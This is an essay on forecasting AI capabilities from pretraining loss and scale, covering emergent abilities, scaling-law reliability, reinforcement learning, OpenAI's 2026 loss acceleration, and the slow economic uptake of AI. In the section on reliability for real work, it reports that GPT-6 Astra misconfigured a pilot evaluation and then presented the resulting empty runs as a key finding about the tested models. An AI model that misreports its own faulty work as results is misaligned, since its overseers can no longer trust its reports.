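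This connects directly to loss. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the probability of the whole answer is exp(−total loss over its digits). *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) combines this with a scaling law. If the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters N, then:

chance of a correct answer ≈ exp(−c × N^−α)

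Here α sets how fast the loss falls, and c is larger for longer or harder answers. Suppose the loss per digit starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. Across five models, the chance of a correct five-digit answer then goes from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Although the loss halves at every step, the scores stay close to zero for the first two models and then rise rapidly.

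The size of the test also matters. With a 0.03% chance of success, the smallest model in this example would on average solve fewer than one of 2,000 problems, so it would usually look unable to do the task. In a passage that the news site The Decoder quotes from their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues blame mainly the choice of measure, and partly test sets too small to detect weak abilities and too few large models to fill in the curve.

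For arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far each answer was from correct using token edit distance, the smallest number of single-token changes that would turn the model's answer into the correct one. A chart from their paper, reproduced in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), shows that edit distance improves much more gradually than exact accuracy on four-digit addition. They also created apparent emergence on purpose in large vision models, where nobody had reported it. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), emergent abilities seemed to appear in these models once Schaeffer applied similarly harsh scoring.

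Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this a year earlier. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They didn't think this settled the matter, because knowing that loss falls isn't enough to predict the model size at which the score will start to rise.

### What remains of the jumps

A jump in ability can matter even when the scoring method explains it. Someone adding up an invoice needs the right total, and a model that gets four digits out of five is no use to them. A program with one wrong line may not run. For this kind of work, all-or-nothing scoring corresponds to usefulness, so users do see a model go from useless to helpful over a fairly small range of loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that abilities which look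 unpredictable under one measure can be predictable under another, and did not argue against using all-or-nothing measures.

Compounding also explains only part of GPT-3's record on two-digit addition, because the answers have at most three digits. If every answer had three digits, each equally likely to be right, the scores would imply that the 125-million-parameter model got 27% of digits right, the 6.7-billion model 49%, the 13-billion model 82% and GPT-3 all of them. These figures rise more gradually than the original scores, but the first 22 points took a more than fiftyfold increase in size, and the next 33 took only a doubling. The real steps were probably steeper, since many of the answers have only two digits. The calculation is rough, and GPT-3 reads and writes tokens, which can contain several digits, but it suggests that something about the models' addition itself changed between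 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fits multiple-choice tests less well, because the answer is a single letter and errors cannot compound. Accuracy on these tests is still all-or-nothing, though, since the model gets no credit for almost choosing the right letter. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore used other measures as well in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They took models saved at many points during training and tested them on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese collection of exam questions. Besides accuracy, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct choice and its Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three measures improved noticeably only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value.

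Du and colleagues therefore propose to define an emergent ability as one that appears only in models whose loss is below a certain threshold. This fits Chinchilla's MMLU result better than a definition by size, and it makes the parameter count less relevant to the second link. But researchers find the threshold by testing models that have already passed it, so the definition helps only with abilities that already exist.

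There is also at least one task where no change of scoring would make progress gradual. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. However, the task is artificial, and the minimum applies to layers, which increase much more slowly than parameters.

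Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly under a pass-or-fail measure but continuously under a finer one. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the finer measure could have given a warning. It apparently could have for long arithmetic, but for MMLU the obvious finer measures stayed flat too.

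### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI tried such forecasts while building GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained much smaller models, measured their loss on its own source code, and fitted a power law to the results. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Private code is a good test because it wasn't in the training data.

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI also forecast one of its abilities by registering predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a coding benchmark in which a model writes short programs and automatic tests check whether they work. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. This makes sense given the formula above, because the logarithm of exp(−c × N^−α) is −c × N^−α, a simple power law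 without the steep part of the curve.

The predictions were very accurate where the method applied, but it did not apply to every problem. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report's chart shows the results for only the third easiest group. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which must be above zero, so the smaller models have to succeed at least occasionally. It can extend a curve that has started to rise, but it can't forecast when a model will first solve a problem that every smaller model fails. Someone predicting transformative AI is mostly interested in problems that no current model can solve.

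The report also describes a task on which the trend changed direction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Researchers had chosen it in a competition to find tasks on which models did worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a worse result.

### How often loss predicts a score

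GPT-4's coding forecast was one success on part of one benchmark. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often this sort of regularity occurs. There was some reason for optimism. Several groups had found that two models with the same pretraining loss tend to do about equally well on benchmarks, even if one has more parameters and the other has seen more text. Some had also found that scores follow a simple curve, such as:

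score = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here x is the model's loss on validation text (text set aside for testing), and a, b and c are constants fitted to each benchmark.

Lourie and colleagues went back to the data behind one of these studies, which covered 46 tasks, and sorted the tasks by how scores changed as loss fell:

- **Predictable:** scores follow the simple curve closely.
- **Inverse:** scores get worse.
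- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction, for example rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improve, but with too much scatter to extrapolate.
- **Trendless:** scores show no relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay flat and then rise steeply, as with an emergent ability.

Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. All 46 were well-known, widely used benchmarks, so the researchers had not sought out unusual cases. The 39% may overstate how often forecasters would succeed, because it counts tasks where a curve fits known results, and a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing the results.

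They also found that conclusions can depend on the validation text. One set of models was trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and another on RedPajama, a different collection. The RedPajama models reach good scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss is measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it is measured on a collection of computer code. The models and their CoQA scores are the same in both comparisons, and only the text used to measure loss differs. The claim that lower loss brings better performance is therefore incomplete unless one names that text, especially when comparing models from different developers.

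Small differences in method had large effects too. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used, and found clearly different patterns on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one group's results but changed direction in the other's. The two setups differed in, among other things, the number of answer choices per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one group's results, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss.

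The BoolQ result is a reason not to treat the 39% as fixed. The group with the narrow range had tested models of at most 1 billion parameters, and performance on a task can look unpredictable at that size but become predictable in larger models. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may make these forecasts more reliable, just as neural network training became more reliable.

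All three authors later helped develop such a method. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of looking for one formula. It learned from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks throughout each run. For a new run, the network received the scores from the first 20% of training and predicted the rest. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The logistic laws did worse even though the researchers gave them the true future loss.

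The network's uncertainty estimates were also good. The range that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%. In 76.6% of comparisons between two training setups, the network correctly predicted which would end up with the better score. It did well on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained only on data from models with 1 billion or fewer.

Hu and colleagues compared two reduced versions of their network, one that used only past scores and another that also used the average loss. Adding the average loss made the predictions worse on eight of the ten main benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the error rose from 0.9 to 1.8 points. The full network did better than either version because it used the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. Averaging these into one number apparently discards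 much of the information about particular abilities. A model's earlier scores on a benchmark predicted its later scores there better than its average loss did.

This is real progress, but on an easier problem than forecasters faced in 2020. To predict how a model will score on existing tests later in training, the network needs that model's earlier scores. Someone who read the GPT-3 announcement and wanted to know about a model a hundred times larger had no early scores from that model.

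The relation between loss and ability also shifts over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov compared 19 open models that Chinese and other developers had released over 18 months. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Among models whose base models had equal loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. He isn't sure that the same holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a forecast that predicts loss exactly can still underestimate ability, by an amount that grows every year.

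### Abilities nobody can name in advance

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking loss is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that AI developers should use it as a common measure. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss on OpenAI's internal code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length. But he says he doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and that today's tests may not cover them.

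Pachocki argues from earlier reductions in loss. According to the summary of the post in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), these brought fluent conversation, then usable step-by-step reasoning, and most recently solutions to open mathematical problems, which began arriving one after another shortly after OpenAI switched to a new model. These are large changes, and the pattern is a sensible reason to expect more. But "transformative" here means something much weaker than a second industrial revolution. The list is also short, and Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing both.

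Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the remark alongside OpenAI's chart. The HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 is a partial exception, but it covered problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. The GPT-4 report contained no comparable forecast for conversation or research mathematics. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, a member of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team similarly said that the loss is predictable and that lower loss brings more intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

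Forecasting that abilities will improve is thus quite different from forecasting which ones will. The evidence for general improvement is strong. GPT-3's average score over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. Averages over many tasks usually do, because sudden gains on some tasks and no gains on others partly cancel out. In 2020, one could safely predict that a model with much lower loss than GPT-3 would be more capable overall.

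Forecasting a particular ability also requires a test for it, smaller models that sometimes pass, and a training method that stays roughly the same. Five-digit addition met the first two conditions in 2020, since GPT-3 already got nearly a tenth of the sums right. WiC provided a test, but models showed no sign of progress on it, and the natural conclusion was wrong. An ability that no one has thought to test meets none of these conditions.

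Pachocki's forecast is of the general kind, which makes it hard to check. It gives a threshold for loss but no date and no measure of the capabilities, so almost any impressive result at the right time would seem to confirm it. Because he is uncertain, he proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. That proposal can be reasonable even if nobody knows what lies beyond those limits. A prediction of transformative AI has to be more specific, because the economic effects depend on which kinds of work AI can do, and the loss does not show which.

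## What besides size has improved models since 2020

Language models have improved enormously since GPT-3, as someone impressed by its size in 2020 might well have predicted. This would be strong evidence for forecasting from size if developers had only made models larger. But they also changed a great deal else, so the prediction may have come true for other reasons. Some of the largest gains came when pretraining loss, which extra size is supposed to reduce, hardly fell.

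### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 continues text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce several similar requests, because lists of questions are common on the web.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this with further training. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which they had the language model respond to many prompts and adjusted its parameters to make responses with high reward-model scores more likely. They called the result InstructGPT.

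Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The two models differ in size about as much as GPT-2 and GPT-3 do. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining took.

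The raters were judging helpfulness, mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers, so this doesn't show that the small model knew more or reasoned better. On several benchmarks, including some for reading comprehension and translation, the tuned models at first did worse than GPT-3, and the researchers had to mix ordinary pretraining back in to recover most of the lost performance. InstructGPT mainly made it easier to get at what GPT-3 had already learned. Pachocki similarly describes modern AI methods in general as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, size still matters, because a better predictor has more intelligence to harness. But a forecaster who followed only parameter counts would have had no reason to expect a large gain in usefulness at a fixed size.

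### Better methods and better text

Developers have also made pretraining more efficient, which researchers measure by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, methods become 2^(t/h) times as efficient after t months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They used more than 200 results that language models had achieved on standard text collections. The range is wide because published models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of greater scale statistically.

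Experiments have given lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had grown 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they took from the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gap came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, above all the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which saves far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, but only for large models.

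Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated improvements in models from improvements in training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models using combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is a poor measure when models have learned from different text. The newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44, which is equivalent to halving it about every 13 months over the six years.

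Training text has increased in quantity and quality. A 2019 collection similar to GPT-2's training set had about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, public collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

These training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and Patel and Han give reasons why the results may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. Changes to the models may also help at large scale by more than a factor of 3.7. Very large runs tend to break down because parameter updates become unstable or the chips run out of memory. Much of the research on model design has gone into preventing this, so its main benefit may be to let developers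 use more compute.

By 2024, a small model could perform about as well as a much larger one from 2022. The research group Epoch AI gives the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, from 2022, a score of 114.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters and scores 116.6. The uncertainty ranges are wide for models this old, so it is safest to treat the scores as equal. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as were used to train GPT-3. It has less than a sixtieth of PaLM's parameters, and by the usual formula, training it took less than a third of PaLM's compute.

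### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that the leading laboratories had released surprisingly strong smaller models that year, but none that were both much larger and dramatically better. By then developers had found another way to improve models, which was to have them write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had released the first of its reasoning models, o1-preview, in September.

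Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Because no human has to rank the answers, developers can run this process at great length. The model also learns to use more tokens productively, for example by checking its own work. A user can then often get a better answer by paying for more computing when running the model, with no change to its parameters.

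Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether reasoning models changed the pace of progress. The researchers used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models);
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
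- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

They fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted later models. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a single straight line did clearly worse.

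A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

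The cause is also hard to isolate, because within a few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on its index became 90% faster from April 2024. That is five months before o1-preview was released, so either the date is imprecise or something else was already helping. For METR's time horizon, the corresponding change was a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

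A comparison of developers supports the reinforcement learning explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, kept their earlier pace until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast. If parameter counts or hardware had driven the change, one might have expected the leading laboratories to speed up together. The separate doublings look more like the result of one method that Anthropic adopted later, though nostalgebraist offers this as a question and others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI help with its research.

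Models have also improved without getting larger. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. The April 2025 version scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, and a July version with the same parameter counts and more training in reasoning scores 145.3. This gain of 6.0 points is over four-fifths of the 7.2-point difference between GPT-3.5 (118.6) and GPT-4 (125.8).

### OpenAI's loss record

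Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much of this progress came from pretraining. In November, Pachocki published a record of OpenAI's base models, the versions that exist right after pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76.

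Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely due to post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4, more than three times the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

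Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used to make the point. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

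| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses are nearly identical, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three models on the same base model or very similar ones. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Scores also rise, though by less, across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 133 to 140 at almost equal loss.

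GPT-4.5, a larger model without the new kind of training, has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. It scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, which also isn't a reasoning model, so the better pretraining probably helped, though less than reinforcement learning did. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum. For a forecaster, a low loss is therefore decent evidence that a model is capable, but a flat loss is poor evidence that progress has stopped.

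Most of Kaplan's argument concerns Pachocki's proposed limits. If developers could not lower the loss any further, Kaplan expects they would put more reinforcement learning into smaller base models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. The measure is also easy to distort. OpenAI tests on code, so a developer could lower this loss by adding more code to the training text, without making the model better at anything else.

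The flat stretch itself is open to doubt. GPT-4o has a larger token vocabulary than GPT-4, so it splits the same code into fewer tokens. Each token is harder to predict, which raises the average loss per token even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its chart understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. But a change of vocabulary cannot explain how o1 and o3 became so much more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss.

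### The acceleration of 2026

The flat stretch ended in February 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out its unreleased internal model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between fourfold and tenfold, according to the summary of METR's analysis in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

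The change greatly affects forecasts. At the earlier rate, loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next threshold of about 0.70, compared with less than five months at the new rate. Nobody could have predicted the change by extending the earlier line.

Scaling laws do not predict a sudden acceleration either. If a developer multiplies training compute by the same factor every year, a power law implies that loss falls by less each year. A sudden acceleration requires a jump in compute, better methods or both. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that growth in compute has not accelerated, but growth in research labour, including the work that AI does, has. That would point to better methods, but the claim is about AI development in general, so one company's compute could still have jumped.

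The pseudonymous gw (2026) proposes such a jump in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. It solved the problems around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had a backlog of ideas and more hardware than its earlier runs used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the best explanation so far.

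Anthropic's curve gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. OpenAI catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up at all. The two companies test on different text, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

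If gw is right, the fastest fall in loss in the record came partly from larger training runs, which would support forecasting from scale. Outsiders cannot check how much those runs contributed, because OpenAI published its losses by date, not by the compute used to train each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis.

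### Two trend breaks at different times

Capability scores began to rise faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In early 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a change then. If loss fully measured progress, the fall in loss and the rise in capability scores should have sped up together.

METR published a possible explanation on December 5, 2026, in a research note by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich that Techkoll describes. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts single tokens, but on a benchmark a model can write thousands of tokens before answering, and models differ in how well they use them. A developer can therefore raise scores by improving either single-token prediction or the use of many tokens. The balance between the two seems to have changed over time in OpenAI's models. Reasoning models brought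 large gains in the use of many tokens while single-token prediction stayed the same. If prediction then improved rapidly in 2026 while gains from longer reasoning slowed, scores could have kept rising steadily.

This fits the table of OpenAI models well, but METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. One could test the hypothesis by limiting all models to very short answers. If it is right, their scores should then follow pretraining loss much more closely, with little change in 2024 and a faster rise in 2026.

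### How much credit scale deserves

All of these other causes depend partly on scale. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed, and a better base model succeeds more often and on harder problems. Chain-of-thought prompting, a forerunner of today's reasoning models, helped only very large models in early experiments. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation that supplies the knowledge later training lets the model use. Someone who believes in scale can therefore accept everything in the table of OpenAI models and still argue that o3 would have been impossible on a base model like GPT-2.

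The gains from better methods also depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who measures the gain in the large run will credit the design with a factor of 4, although most of that gain would not exist without the growth in compute. Davidson thinks the error is small when a company compares each year's model with the last, because compute grows only a few-fold in a year. The error could be much larger over the whole period since GPT-3.

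Compute also kept growing. Even Ho and colleagues, with their high estimate of algorithmic progress, concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms to the improvement of language models up to 2023. Since then, outsiders have tended to overestimate how much compute models took to train. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had estimated. That limit is still about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A year earlier, the writer Ethan Mollick had reported, in a note quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model either and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

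By a rough calculation, added compute might account for 40 to 50% of the gain in pretraining since GPT-3, measured in factors of ten. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, announced 77 months after GPT-3, took about 75 times as much compute. Over the same period, methods and text became about 60 times as efficient if the compute needed for a given result halved every 13 months, as in Patel and Han's small experiments, or about 800 times as efficient if it halved every eight months. Both rates are extrapolated beyond the years studied. The calculation also leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so compute probably accounts for a smaller share of the improvement users notice.

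Parameter growth accounts for an even smaller share of the improvement. MAI-Base-2 has fewer active parameters than GPT-3, so all of the growth in training compute came from processing more text. The total parameter count, the figure most like the one that impressed people in 2020, grew sixteenfold, but this is the smallest of the estimated increases between the two models.

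## From abilities to economic and social effects

Loss and test scores measure a model's performance, but the model changes the economy only when people put it to work, and most of the effort that requires happens outside AI laboratories. By late 2026 AI had solved famous mathematical problems and set off one of the largest investment booms in American peacetime history, yet economists still had trouble finding its effect in the productivity statistics. They disagree about whether the wider economic effects will take a few years or several decades to appear.

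### Between a model and its effects

A model first has to be reliable enough to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

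A flawed draft can still save time, depending on how long it takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, a model's draft is acceptable with probability p, and the person checks every draft and redoes the bad ones from scratch:

expected time = checking time + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

If p is 0.65 and checking takes 10 minutes, the task takes 31 minutes on average, about half as long as before. If checking takes 40 minutes, the task takes 61 minutes and the model saves no time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same model can transform one job and leave another unchanged. Automatic tests can check a program in seconds, while checking a market analysis may mean redoing much of it.

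The work must also be worth more than the model costs to run. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. But models are getting cheaper to run. In a US Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a job that costs $90 today would cost $10 in two years.

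Someone also has to build a product around the model. OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, but few other people used it directly. Two and a half years later, ChatGPT offered a tuned successor of GPT-3 through a free chat window.

In medicine, transport and finance, a firm may need a regulator's permission, or a licensed professional who accepts responsibility for the result. These requirements can delay a product that works well in tests, sometimes for good reason. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals used. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases.

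Reorganising the work usually takes longest. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, carried out between late February and early April 2026. The survey found that 67% of firms used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of those users, or about one in five of all firms, had already seen productivity gains. Asked about the main obstacle to using more AI, 38% named a lack of use cases. Genre and Parpais conclude that the main challenge is now using AI to improve how a firm works, more than adopting it.

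### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in 1881 and 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations opened.

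In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Builders made these factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

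Few owners would tear down a profitable factory to do this, so much of the change had to wait for new buildings. Rinehart (2026), retelling David's history in testimony to the US Senate banking committee, places the turning point after 1914–17 and mentions looser regulation that allowed manufacturers to experiment. David also stressed that electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in those years. He credited the spread of electric motors with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

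Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a general model of this kind of delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When firms adopt a major new technology, they spend heavily on things that statisticians do not record as investment, such as retraining staff and redesigning processes. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year, and it assigns ten of them to reorganise the work. Output falls to 90 units while the number of workers stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers are producing something valuable, but it doesn't appear in the accounts. Once they return to their old jobs, the firm might produce 120 units. Measured productivity would then be 20% higher than at the start, which overstates the gain because some of the output comes from an asset that nobody counted. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises,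 like a J.

After correcting for investments connected with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

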